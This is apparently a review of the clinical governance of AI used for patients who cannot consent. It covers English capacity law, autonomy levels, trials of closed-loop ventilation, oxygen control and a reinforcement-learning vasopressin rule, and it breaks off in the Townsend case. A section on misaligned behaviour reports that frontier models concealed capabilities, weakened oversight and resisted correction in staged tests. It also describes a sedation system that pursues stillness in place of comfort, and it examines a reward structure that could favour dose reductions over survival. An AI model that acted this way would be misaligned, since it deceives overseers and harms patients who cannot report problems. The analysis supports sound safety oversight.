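# Clinical governance of AI systems that manage care for patients who cannot consent

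## Who are the patients who cannot consent, and what does clinical governance of AI mean for them?

Medical treatment normally requires consent, which means that a doctor explains the options and the patient agrees or refuses. Patients who are unconscious, sedated, confused, severely demented or very young may be unable to do either, so other people have to decide for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in their care, usually by advising staff and sometimes by adjusting a treatment directly. Clinical governance is the set of arrangements that hold a care organisation accountable for the quality and safety of care, including named responsibility, standards, audit, incident reporting and review. These arrangements must also cover any AI that a hospital or care home uses.

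### Capacity

Whether a patient can consent depends on capacity, the ability to understand, retain and weigh information about a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Jurisdictions word the test differently. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review on another subject, reports broad agreement on four elements: understanding the relevant information, reasoning about it, appreciating one's own situation and its consequences, and communicating a choice. A patient can lack only one of these. For example, a man with delirium might accurately recite the risks of an operation but fail to appreciate his own situation because he believes the operation is for another patient.

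UK law presumes that everyone aged 16 or over has capacity. According to the British Medical Association's *Treating those aged 16 and over who lack capacity to consent* (2024), a clinician who doubts a patient's capacity must consider whether the patient can make the specific decision at the time it needs to be made. A patient may therefore be able to choose who visits but unable to weigh up heart surgery. The more complicated or serious the decision, the more evidence of capacity the clinician needs. The professional who proposes the treatment is responsible for assessing capacity.

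A diagnosis alone does not establish that a patient cannot consent to treatment. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had the capacity to make treatment decisions, though the studies varied widely in design and results.

A patient's ability to converse is also a poor guide to whether they can consent. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* reports that 52 of 195 patients on general medical wards (26.7%) could not consent. Thirty-eight were obvious cases because they were unconscious, unable to communicate, or too impaired to recall their own name or date of birth. The other 14, about one in eleven of the patients who had seemed well enough to assess, were identified only by a psychiatric assessment. In the 24 difficult cases described in *Clinical ethics case consultation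 in a university department of cardiology*, 21 patients lacked capacity for some or all of the time, and seven of them could still talk.

### The main groups

In intensive care, the loss of capacity is often temporary and deliberate, because staff sedate patients to help them tolerate a breathing tube. The pilot study *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU* counted patients as lacking capacity if they were under moderate or deep sedation, or had delirium (sudden, fluctuating confusion) or encephalopathy (a disturbance of brain function). Comatose patients also lack capacity, but staff cannot wake them by reducing sedation.

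Delirium comes and goes, so a patient may lack capacity at midnight and have it the next morning. Capacity lost to advanced dementia does not return, and as the disease progresses, people lose the ability to make harder decisions before easier ones. Adults with a severe learning disability may never have had the capacity to decide about complex treatment. Newborns and small children have not yet developed capacity, but people with parental responsibility can consent for them. Relatives of an adult do not automatically have this power in England and Wales.

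Across these groups, some patients once had capacity and lost it, while others never had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* emphasizes this distinction because it determines what anyone can know about the patient's own view. A woman with dementia has made decades of choices, while a newborn has made none. Other patients fall in between. A child, or an adult with a mild learning disability, may be unable to follow the consequences of two treatments but still care a great deal about painting, dancing or a particular friend, and a person deciding for them can take that seriously.

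### Deciding for someone else

A surrogate is a person who decides, or speaks, for a patient without capacity, such as a relative or an attorney whom the patient appointed earlier. Two standards guide these decisions. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate respects the patient's autonomy by trying to work out what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orthodox ranking in which surrogates first follow any advance instructions from the patient, otherwise use substituted judgement, and turn to best interests only when the patient never had capacity or left too little evidence of what they would have chosen.

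England and Wales apply a single standard, best interests, to everyone instead of using that ranking. The standard is broad, covering the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values as well as the medical benefits and burdens. The BMA adds that decision-makers must make a reasonable effort to put themselves in the patient's place, so much of substituted judgement survives as evidence about best interests. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, uses the phrase "overall benefit" for a similar idea. Under the GMC's *Circumstances that affect the decision-making process*, the doctor leading the patient's care decides if there is no binding refusal and nobody else holds legal authority. The doctor must consult the people close to the patient, aim for agreement with them, and consider which option least restricts the patient's future choices. In England and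 Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides the authority to do this.

An advance decision allows an adult with capacity to refuse a specified treatment in case they later lose capacity. If it meets the legal criteria and fits the circumstances, it is likely to bind the doctors. It can only be used to refuse treatment, so in the UK a patient's written request that doctors never stop life-sustaining treatment is good evidence of the patient's wishes but is not binding.

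Dementia makes all of these ideas harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical woman who prizes her intellect and records that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Years later she has the disease, enjoys gardening and music, and no longer wants to die. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a patient's earlier wishes should prevail once she has lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska argues instead that a patient who can still value something, such as her family, has present interests that count, even if she needs help to act on them. The English standard lists both past and present wishes but does not specify their relative weight.

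### What goes missing when the patient cannot speak

Clinical governance entered the English National Health Service (NHS) in the late 1990s. Scally and Donaldson defined it as a framework that makes NHS organisations "accountable for continuously improving the quality of their services". *Quality Indicators as Tools for Clinical Governance in Healthcare* lists the framework's core elements: clear lines of responsibility, quality improvement work such as clinical audit, policies for managing risk, and procedures for finding and remedying poor performance. *Clinical governance implementation in a selected teaching emergency department* sets out a later model with seven pillars, including patient and public involvement. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, governance of AI extends to how an organisation develops or selects a tool, fits it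 into clinical work, and measures and monitors its effects.

Most of clinical governance depends on somebody noticing when care goes wrong, and patients often do. They report that a new tablet makes them dizzy, query a dose that has doubled overnight, refuse a scan meant for someone else, and complain afterwards. Staff reports cannot replace what patients notice. *Patient safety in primary care* cites one study in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events, and a survey of 2,582 hospital patients in which 29% described negative effects of their care. Physicians classified 71% of those cases as adverse events.

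Patients who cannot speak lose this role even when their minds are clear. *Communication difficulties in mechanically ventilated voiceless patients in intensive care units* describes a patient who had an itchy bandage over a nasal tube and no way to say so. The patient shook their head and grew agitated, and staff kept telling them to stay still and calm. An AI system with only heart rate and movement data would have had the same trouble telling an itch from agitation.

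*Exploring patient safety outcomes for people with learning disabilities* describes research in which hospital staff did not always recognise or report safety problems affecting these patients. Most of the problems were delays and omissions of care, but incident reports concentrated on immediate or potential physical harm. Carers helped to uncover or prevent harm.

Newborns depend wholly on adults, who may not have the facts. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that only about 20% of units consistently told families about treatment errors. Units with an electronic reporting system were much more likely to be in the high-error group (odds ratio 4.75), probably because they recorded more of the errors they made. A low incident count is therefore weak evidence that a ward is safe when its patients cannot report errors themselves, whether or not the ward uses AI.

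Relatives can supply part of what is missing. A worker interviewed for *The Family's Contribution to Patient Safety* recalled a family pointing out that their mother's wristband carried another person's name. England's national scheme, Martha's Rule, builds on this kind of knowledge by giving patients, families and staff a number to call for a rapid review by a different team. The name commemorates Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who developed sepsis as a hospital patient and died in 2021. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had reached intensive care earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026). In June 2026 the government committed to extending the scheme across maternity and neonatal wards.

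NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls, of which families and carers made 9,682, staff 1,937 and patients 1,862. About a third concerned acute deterioration. From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the early warning score, a standard tally of signs such as heart rate and temperature, would have triggered a review anyway. In 1,816 of 2,255 deterioration calls (81%), the score would not have done so, and 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

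People call when they think nobody is responding, so they seldom call about a patient whose score has already brought a doctor to the bed. The 81% is therefore not the score's failure rate, and NHS England advises caution in interpreting the numbers. The calls still show that people at the bedside notice things that routine measurements miss. This matters for AI because many clinical systems work from those same measurements.

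Patients without capacity get only part of the scheme's benefit. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse, and the answers prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, but sedated patients cannot answer. Among 323 deterioration calls about people aged 18 or under, families made 280, staff made 43 and the young patients made none. Patients who cannot call for themselves then depend on having a relative who knows the number exists. NHS England (2026) reported that people with a higher education were four times more likely to have heard of the scheme, and that awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups.

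### Misaligned behaviour

Some AI errors are malfunctions, but others occur because a system effectively pursues the wrong goal. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society". In patient care, it is more useful to define misaligned behaviour slightly more widely, as behaviour that serves a goal other than the one clinicians and patients think the system has. The cause may be a badly chosen target, a commercial aim of the maker, or a goal the model learned in training.

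A system can have the wrong goal without anything like malice. A developer might train a sedation system to keep patients still, assuming that still patients are comfortable. Giving more sedative to the patient with the itchy bandage would then count as a success. Musheno makes a related distinction about the most advanced general-purpose models in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Such models have concealed capabilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction in staged tests, but studies have not shown that released models hold a lasting objective incompatible with human control. The staged tests are reason enough to look for such behaviour in a hospital, but they don't measure how often it would occur there.

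### How far the system acts alone

How much harm a wrong goal can do depends partly on what the system may do without a person's approval. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five autonomy levels. The table applies them to sedation, with illustrative bedside examples that are not from the paper.

| Level | Name | Bedside example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the night's sedative doses and blood pressure readings. |
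| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose. A doctor who agrees writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order for the lower dose. The pump changes only after a clinician approves that order. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It changes the pump rate itself, within limits that a doctor has set. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages sedation over several days, revising targets and switching drugs as the patient's condition changes. |

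Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. Between A1 and A2, the system begins to prepare orders that are ready to run, so the safeguard becomes a person's explicit and informed approval of each one. A tired doctor's reflexive approval would not qualify. Between A2 and A3, a person no longer approves each case. Closed-loop control, in which a device repeatedly measures the patient and adjusts the treatment without an order for each change, lies beyond the second boundary.

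The step to A3 creates a problem for patients whose capacity fluctuates. In UK practice, the professional who proposes a treatment assesses the patient's capacity at the time of the decision. When a device makes two hundred small changes overnight, no professional proposes any of them, and nothing prompts anyone to check whether the patient has regained capacity. Staff have to schedule that check separately.

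A level describes a task in its actual workflow rather than a product, so the same software can be A1 in one hospital and A3 in another. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* warns that a single label can hide important differences in what a system recommends, what it carries out and who can override it. The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would give the same system the same level. They treat more autonomy as optional, and tie any grant of authority to an "autonomy safety case" that records the evidence for it.

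A companion paper, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), covers systems that act on the body through connected machines. It argues that such a system must be competent, but that how much it may do should also depend on whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and contain its consequences. This framework, too, is conceptual and still needs empirical validation. For patients who cannot speak, detection looks like the weakest of the four conditions, since the person who would feel the failure first cannot report it.

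### An invented case

In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman has a cardiac arrest at home in England, and paramedics restart her heart. She is now in intensive care, sedated and on a ventilator. She made no advance decision and appointed no attorney. Her son visits every afternoon. The consultant leading her care is responsible for deciding what is in her best interests and has to consult her son about what she would want.

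The unit uses an AI system with four functions:

- It adjusts the ventilator within limits that the consultant set that morning (A3).
- It proposes doses of sedative and of a drug that supports her blood pressure, and prepares each order for a doctor to approve (A2).
- It summarises her record for the ward round (A0).
- It estimates her chance of recovery and displays the figure to staff (A0, or A1 if it also recommends a course of action).

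The levels measure authority to act, while Liu and Liu record a system's influence on decisions separately. In this case the two differ. The ventilator function has the most authority, yet a nurse may be able to spot and undo a bad setting within minutes. The recovery estimate has almost no authority, but if it leads the consultant and the son to conclude that further treatment is futile, staff will withdraw life support, and she will die whether or not the estimate was right.

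## What do AI systems now do in the care of these patients?

Most AI systems used in the care of patients without capacity report measurements to staff, who decide what to do. A few machines change the treatment themselves. In intensive care, the best-tested of these is a fixed-rule controller, which applies formulas and thresholds written by engineers. Learned models, which get their behaviour from data, mostly give information or advice. Staff can look up the goal a fixed-rule controller was built to meet, but they have to infer a learned model's goal from its training and behaviour.

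The table places six systems on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale. Liu and Liu did not rate these systems, so the levels are inferred from how each one works.

| System | Level | Input | Output | Who acts | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that summarises notes | A0 | Text of the record | Summary or draft letter | Doctor or nurse | Mostly research studies |
| Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index | A0 or A1 | Arterial pressure waveform | Likelihood of low blood pressure | Doctor or nurse | Cleared for sale in the US |
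| Wearable monitoring in assisted living | A1 | Body-worn sensors | Alerts | Care staff | In sustained use |
| Learned rule for starting vasopressin | A1, if a hospital adopted it | Hourly measurements from the record | "Start" or "do not start" | Doctor | Past records only |
| O2matic PRO100 | A3 | Finger probe for blood oxygen | New oxygen flow | The device | Randomised trial, 300 adults |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | A3 | Blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, airway pressure | New ventilator settings | The ventilator, within limits | Randomised trial, 1,201 adults |

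### Risk scores and alerts

*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) identified 36 AI-enabled devices for intensive care on the US or EU market as of July 2025. Thirty-two of them mainly assess the patient's condition. Fifteen work from physiological signals such as heart tracings, nine from the electronic record and nine from images. Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, uses record data to estimate an adult's risk of developing sepsis within 24 hours. The T3 Platform turns bedside and laboratory readings into risk indices for newborns and children. Pacmed Critical predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it.

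The fact that a device is on the market is weak evidence that it improves patients' outcomes. Of the 27 devices available in the US, 24 went through a pathway called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The two products can still differ in important ways. For three imaging devices, the earlier product was used for different conditions and imaged different parts of the body. Freyer and colleagues warn against confusing clearance with proven benefit.

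Accuracy also tends to fall when a model is used at a new hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a narrative review, gives AUROC values of roughly 0.80 to over 0.90 for predicting sepsis and a severe form of lung failure. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was lower for patients from outside the original data, and the review found only limited evidence of better patient outcomes.

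A risk score affects care only when someone responds to it, for instance by monitoring the patient more closely or ordering a test earlier. Intensive care staff already deal with many alarms. If a patient is conscious, a nurse can ask how they feel and may resolve the alert within a minute, but the same alert for a sedated patient may require a blood test or a scan.

Pain is the clearest example of what these patients cannot report. One of the 36 devices, the PMD-200, monitors anaesthetised adults for nociception, the body's response to stimuli that would hurt an awake person. It could help a patient who cannot speak, but staff cannot check its reading against the usual standard, the patient's own account. The same problem applies to systems that infer pain from the expression or movements of a person with severe dementia, so developers have to train them on somebody else's judgement of who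 was in pain.

### Language models that summarise and advise

Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, arrange AI for intensive care in five groups, which they call paradigms. They sort by how many kinds of task a system performs and how many patients it covers:

1. A narrow tool for one patient, such as a predictor of low blood pressure.
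2. A narrow tool for many patients, such as a list that ranks the whole unit by risk.
3. A broad system for one patient, which might combine notes, scans and vital signs to suggest diagnoses and treatments.
4. A broad system for many patients, which might also allocate beds and set priorities.
5. An "orchestrating" system that coordinates other software, devices and staff across the unit.

All the approved products identified belong to the first two groups. As of May 2025, regulators had approved only two medical devices based on large language models, one in the EU and one in the UK, and neither was for intensive care. Current device law could stretch to cover the third and fourth groups. It fits orchestrating systems badly because regulators assess products individually, while the behaviour of an orchestrating system depends on interactions among many products.

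Language models are reaching hospital wards despite a lack of approved products. Researchers are testing them for summarising records, drafting discharge letters and predicting deterioration. Software that only drafts a letter may fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so a hospital could adopt it even if no regulator has examined it. Freyer and colleagues also found that some products already on sale for clinicians would count as medical devices in the EU but lacked the required approval.

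Language models can produce plausible false statements and can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the summary of the 71-year-old woman's record wrongly stated that she was allergic to penicillin. An awake patient might correct the mistake on the ward round, but she cannot, and her son may not know whether she has the allergy. Summarising records is at A0, the lowest level of autonomy, yet the error could change which antibiotic she receives.

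### A dosing rule learned from past patients

In septic shock, a severe infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. No randomised trial has settled when to add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule using reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the actions that earn the highest total numerical reward.

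The OVISS study used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, divided into one-hour steps. For each hour, the program received 14 changing measurements and background facts such as age, and output whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score, and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. Like the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis model, the program learned entirely from past records.

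The researchers then compared the rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 other patients in 227 US hospitals. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients. The rule recommended it in 87%, typically when the patient was on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When the doctors' actions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

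A retrospective study like this can show what a rule would have recommended, where that differs from practice, and whether patients whose care happened to match the rule did better. It cannot show that the rule made the difference, since no doctor was following it. One of the OVISS methods, weighted importance sampling, estimates how the rule would perform by averaging past patients' rewards, with more weight on those whose treatment resembled what the rule would have recommended. That works only if the record captures everything important that separates those patients from the rest. For more than half of the 10,217 patients, the rule recommended a drug that their doctors never gave, so any estimate of how they would have fared on it has to come from other patients.

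The model had no information on the source of the infection or on when doctors controlled that source. An unmeasured factor with only a moderate link to both the treatment pattern and death (a risk ratio of about 1.46 with each) could explain the whole association. The association with mortality also depended on modelling choices, losing statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps and when they weighted all parts of the reward equally.

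Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS as a worked example of how to read such studies. They note that the reward subtracted 20 points for death and added one for a fall in norepinephrine dose. Small rewards that recur hour after hour can therefore outweigh the penalty. On those two figures alone, ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, twenty dose reductions would cancel out one death. It is unknown whether this distorted the rule, and Murray and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis with a reward in which nothing can outweigh death. They also find the projected benefit larger than earlier evidence would predict. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect.

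Kalimouttou and colleagues say the model would need randomised trials before bedside use. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study provides reasonable grounds for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not for a hospital to let the model prepare orders.

### Machines that adjust treatment themselves

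Closed-loop ventilation has gone much further. INTELLiVENT-ASV is an automatic mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. According to *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, it resets breath size and rate with each breath. It also adjusts the oxygen concentration and the pressure that holds the lungs open between breaths. In that protocol, staff limit the oxygen to 30–100% and the pressure to 5–12 centimetres of water.

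The system uses published formulas to find the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a critical care website, describes presets for normal lungs, acute lung failure, chronically high carbon dioxide and brain injury, any of which a clinician can override. The brain injury preset sets a higher target for blood oxygen and a narrower range for carbon dioxide.

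*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the first large randomised trial of this approach, ACTiVE. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of the start of ventilation. They randomised 1,514 patients, and the analysis covered 1,201. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with the automatic system and 16.3 with staff following a protocol, which was not a significant difference.

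Severe shortage of oxygen in the blood was less common with the automatic system (16.0% against 21.1%), and so were rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down (14.4% against 20.3%). Neither difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. Deaths within 28 days were similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.86 to 1.25, so moderate harm and moderate benefit both remain possible. The Bottom Line therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes.

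Earlier trials had been more favourable. In a meta-analysis of 62 trials with about 5,000 patients, summarised in NEJM Clinician, automated weaning shortened ventilation in adults by 1.7 days on average. Most of those trials were small or took place in units where practice varied, according to NEJM Clinician's comment on ACTiVE. In ACTiVE, staff checked at least three times a day whether each patient in the comparison group could come off the ventilator. Automation may therefore help most where ordinary care is less consistent, although ACTiVE did not test that.

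The trial used deferred consent, in which staff enrolled patients first and then sought written consent within 72 hours from the patient or a substitute decision-maker. Staff did not obtain consent for 313 patients, about a fifth of those randomised, so the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis, and the published results do not include their outcomes. The proportion excluded was similar in the two groups, so the comparison is probably fair.

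Simpler controllers adjust only oxygen. In the 2026 SAVE-O2 AI trial, appraised by Critical Care Reviews, Douin and colleagues tested one of these, the O2matic PRO100, on 300 acutely ill adults in four US hospitals. The patients were breathing for themselves, and only about a quarter were in intensive care. The device kept their blood oxygen within the accepted range 85% of the time, compared with 63% when staff adjusted the flow. The trial showed no improvement in respiratory failure, length of stay or deaths, but it was too small to provide much evidence on any of them.

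Two details of that trial matter for patients who cannot speak. The gain was 28 percentage points when measured by the device's own sensor, but only 14 when measured by the hospital's independent oxygen monitor, which every participant also wore. A ward that relied on the device's sensor would have overestimated the benefit. One patient had a nosebleed after a poor sensor signal led the device to raise the flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute while the patient slept. The device's alarms sounded only in the patient's room.

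Automatic systems can also control the oxygen given to extremely premature babies, for whom both too little and too much are dangerous. These systems reduce the time babies spend outside the target oxygen range and their caregivers' workload, according to *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (2026).

### Dementia and long-term care

Outside hospital, monitoring often replaces a person in the room. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review due to appear in a 2027 journal volume, examines 93 systems for remote care. It is not limited to dementia, and many of the systems serve people who can make their own decisions.

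Of the 93 systems, 67 analyse data, issue alerts or make recommendations, and people keep authority over care. Another 14 prepare or trigger an action that a person must authorise or supervise. Eight carry out an action within set rules without immediate confirmation, and four only collect or pass on data. Most are far from everyday use, with 52 at the laboratory prototype stage. Another 30 have reached a pilot or a test with real users, and four are in sustained use.

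In all four established systems, people take any action, not the AI. One system monitors residents of assisted-living communities through wearable devices. The other three track cancer symptoms, heart failure, and lung function after a transplant. Home lung function tests require the patient to follow instructions and blow into a device, so their success is little evidence of what would work for someone with severe dementia.

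For 24 of the 93 systems, the papers either described no identifiable governance mechanism or gave too little information for the reviewers to classify one. The reviewers counted measures such as human oversight, a means of override, an audit trail and safety limits as governance, but not data protection alone. Ragusa and colleagues treat this as a gap in reporting and caution that it does not prove the safeguards were missing. A care home deciding whether to buy one of these systems would still be unable to assess its safeguards from the paper.

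Information about oversight was missing most often for systems that only alert or recommend (20 of 67), and was missing for only one of the 14 systems that need a person's authorisation. Designers may feel less need to describe oversight when a person makes the final decision. But in a care home at night, an alert about a resident with dementia protects the resident only if a particular member of staff has to answer it.

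Sixteen of the 93 systems involve robots, and none of those is in sustained use. One design aims to prevent unsafe attempts to leave the bed. When bed sensors and thermal sensing detect that a patient is about to get up, a mobile robot speaks to the patient, and a robotic arm can hand over objects. However, if a developer counted every prevented exit as a success, the system would end up treating a resident's wish to walk as a problem to correct.

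Companies have brought companion robots to market by keeping them out of medical care. ElliQ, a talking robot for older adults, starts conversations and gives reminders, but its maker does not intend it to detect or treat illness. Some users may find its unprompted conversation intrusive, and a user with advanced dementia might be unable to say so or switch it off.

### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through several steps, such as searching a record, running a calculation and drafting an order. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents published up to July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, past data and small panels of experts. Researchers measured accuracy more consistently than safety, the reliability of each step or the effect on clinical work.

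The systems closest to clinical use have narrow authority. Ragusa and colleagues describe a conversational system that follows up with patients with heart failure while nurses keep control of treatment. Another design, for elder care, uses several language-model agents to give reminders and alert caregivers, also without authority over care. Freyer and colleagues found no studies of agents in intensive care when they wrote their paper on regulation. A hospital that deploys an agent for patients without capacity will therefore have to produce much of the evidence itself.

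### What staff have and have not handed over

Staff have handed AI systems the task of keeping a measured quantity, such as blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide, within a range. In ACTiVE, they also handed over part of taking patients off the ventilator. The system lowered its support step by step, could run a test of unaided breathing, and restored support if the patient struggled. The treating clinician still chose the targets and decided whether to remove the breathing tube.

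No system described here decides on its own to start a new drug in a critically ill patient. The dosing function in the invented case prepares orders for a doctor to approve, and even that goes further than the OVISS evidence would support. The systems also do not assess capacity, determine best interests or withdraw treatment, though some produce forecasts that can strongly influence those decisions.

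The label "AI" is a poor guide to how much control a machine has over treatment. INTELLiVENT-ASV is not among the 36 devices in the market survey, which covered products identified as AI. A hospital that compiled its AI register the same way could list a tool that reads chest X-rays but omit the ventilator that adjusts a sedated patient's treatment with every breath.

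## What does the law require when a patient cannot consent?

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions for people aged 16 and over who cannot decide for themselves. The Act predates the use of AI systems in bedside care and contains no rules about them. It places duties on the people who assess capacity, decide what is best for the patient, and give the treatment. A hospital that uses AI has to know who holds each duty and whether that person can still perform it properly while relying on the system's output.

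### Testing capacity

Under the Act, a patient lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, for example from delirium, a stroke or sedative drugs, makes them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. The assessor decides this on the balance of probabilities. Staff must first take all practicable steps to help the patient decide, and they cannot infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice.

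For a sedated patient, a practicable step might be to lighten the sedation and ask, but the chance to do so can pass quickly. The May issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), a case digest by a London barristers' chambers, describes RH, a 35-year-old man who was critically ill after a second liver transplant. Doctors stopped his sedative for a few hours in March 2026, but restarted it when he said he was in pain. When the parties sought further evidence on his capacity, he could not stay conscious long enough to discuss his care.

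A finding of incapacity also has to match the decision being made. In another 2026 case in the same digest, a judge found that a woman could not decide about contact with people who might abuse her, but he refused to extend that finding to ordinary contact, such as going into a shop to buy something. An electronic record with a single box marked "lacks capacity" fits this law badly, because any AI system that reads the box will apply a finding about one decision to all the others.

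### Working out best interests

Once a patient lacks capacity for a decision, section 4 of the Act lists what the decision-maker must do:

1. Avoid assumptions based merely on the patient's age, appearance, condition or behaviour.
2. Consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and when.
3. Encourage the patient to take part as fully as possible.
4. Where the treatment sustains life, not be motivated by a desire to bring about the patient's death.
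5. Consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, especially written statements, along with the beliefs, values and other factors that would have influenced them.
6. Consult carers, relatives and others with an interest in the patient's welfare, where practicable and appropriate.

The decision-maker must also consider all other relevant circumstances. *Is Mental Capacity Law Law?* (Coggon, 2025) calls the list a non-exhaustive, unranked checklist, and argues that judges who apply it are exercising something closer to an administrative power than a legal one. The Act gives no formula for weighing these factors, so a developer who wanted to build "best interests" into software would have to choose the weights.

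A recent judgment shows what the law requires in place of consent. *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026), a post on the barrister Alex Ruck Keene's website, Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports the case of RFA, a 60-year-old woman with a profound brain injury. The Court of Protection, the specialist court for people without capacity, had to decide whether her tube feeding should continue. Five years after the injury, recovery was unlikely. She could not speak or reliably signal yes or no, and she depended on others for nearly everything.

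The judge nevertheless found, "by a fine margin", that feeding should continue. RFA did not appear to be in pain. A visiting doctor had watched her recognise her husband and daughter from across a room and respond to the music of Robbie Williams, reportedly one of her favourite artists. Her daughter, born after fertility treatment, had been at the centre of her life. A system that worked from heart rate or blood test data would have missed most of the evidence that decided the case.

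The judge gave less weight to what RFA might once have said about being kept alive. It's hard to show that a healthy person had so diminished a state in mind when they spoke, and relatives who remember a "fighter" are describing somebody who had not yet experienced it. Written statements are better evidence, but they can also become outdated. 39 Essex Chambers describes a woman, AS, who signed a statement in June 2025 asking for all treatment necessary to prolong her life. She had a massive stroke about two months later. During a later hospital stay, while she had capacity to decide, she refused to have a feeding tube put back. An AI summary of her record that included the statement but left out the refusal would mislead whoever had to make the next decision.

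### Protection for staff, and the duty to consult

Touching a patient without consent is ordinarily unlawful. Section 5 of the Act protects staff and carers from liability for this if they take reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity, and reasonably believe that the patient lacks it and that what they are doing is in the patient's best interests. The law then treats them as if the patient had been able to consent and had done so. Section 5 does not excuse negligence or override a valid advance refusal.

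The protection depends on a person's belief, which a ventilator cannot have. When a closed-loop device changes its settings overnight, the relevant belief is presumably that of the clinician who chose the targets and limits, and it has to remain reasonable as the patient's condition changes. This is an inference from the Act, but it gives hospitals a practical reason to record who set the limits and when someone last reviewed them.

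Hospitals sometimes neglect the duty to consult even when no technology is involved. 39 Essex Chambers' March *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes a Welsh health board that failed to consult a patient's attorney about life-sustaining treatment. The patient's care changed only after the attorney, an experienced solicitor, went to court. The board acknowledged that it had acted unlawfully, and the court penalised it in costs. The editors say such failures are not uncommon, but this attorney was unusual in having the skill and persistence to challenge one.

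An NHS body must instruct an independent mental capacity advocate if it proposes serious medical treatment for a patient who cannot consent and there is no suitable person to consult apart from paid or professional carers. The same duty applies before it arranges a stay of more than 28 days in hospital or eight weeks in a care home. Staff can give urgent treatment without waiting for an advocate.

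Serious medical treatment includes withholding or withdrawing treatment when the consequences are serious or the benefits and risks are finely balanced. The advocate can meet the patient in private, examine relevant records, try to establish the patient's wishes, look for alternatives and seek another medical opinion. The NHS body must take the advocate's report into account, but the advocate cannot veto its decision. An advocate who checks the records will see an AI system's influence only if the hospital has saved the system's output there.

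### The Townsend case

The Court of Appeal case *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), a dispute over dialysis, raised the question of whether doctors can take some decisions outside the best-interests process. Robert Barnor collapsed with a stroke in April 2025. Further strokes left him with extensive and irreversible brain damage, and he remained in intensive care. He already had kidney disease, and after his collapse he came to depend on dialysis.

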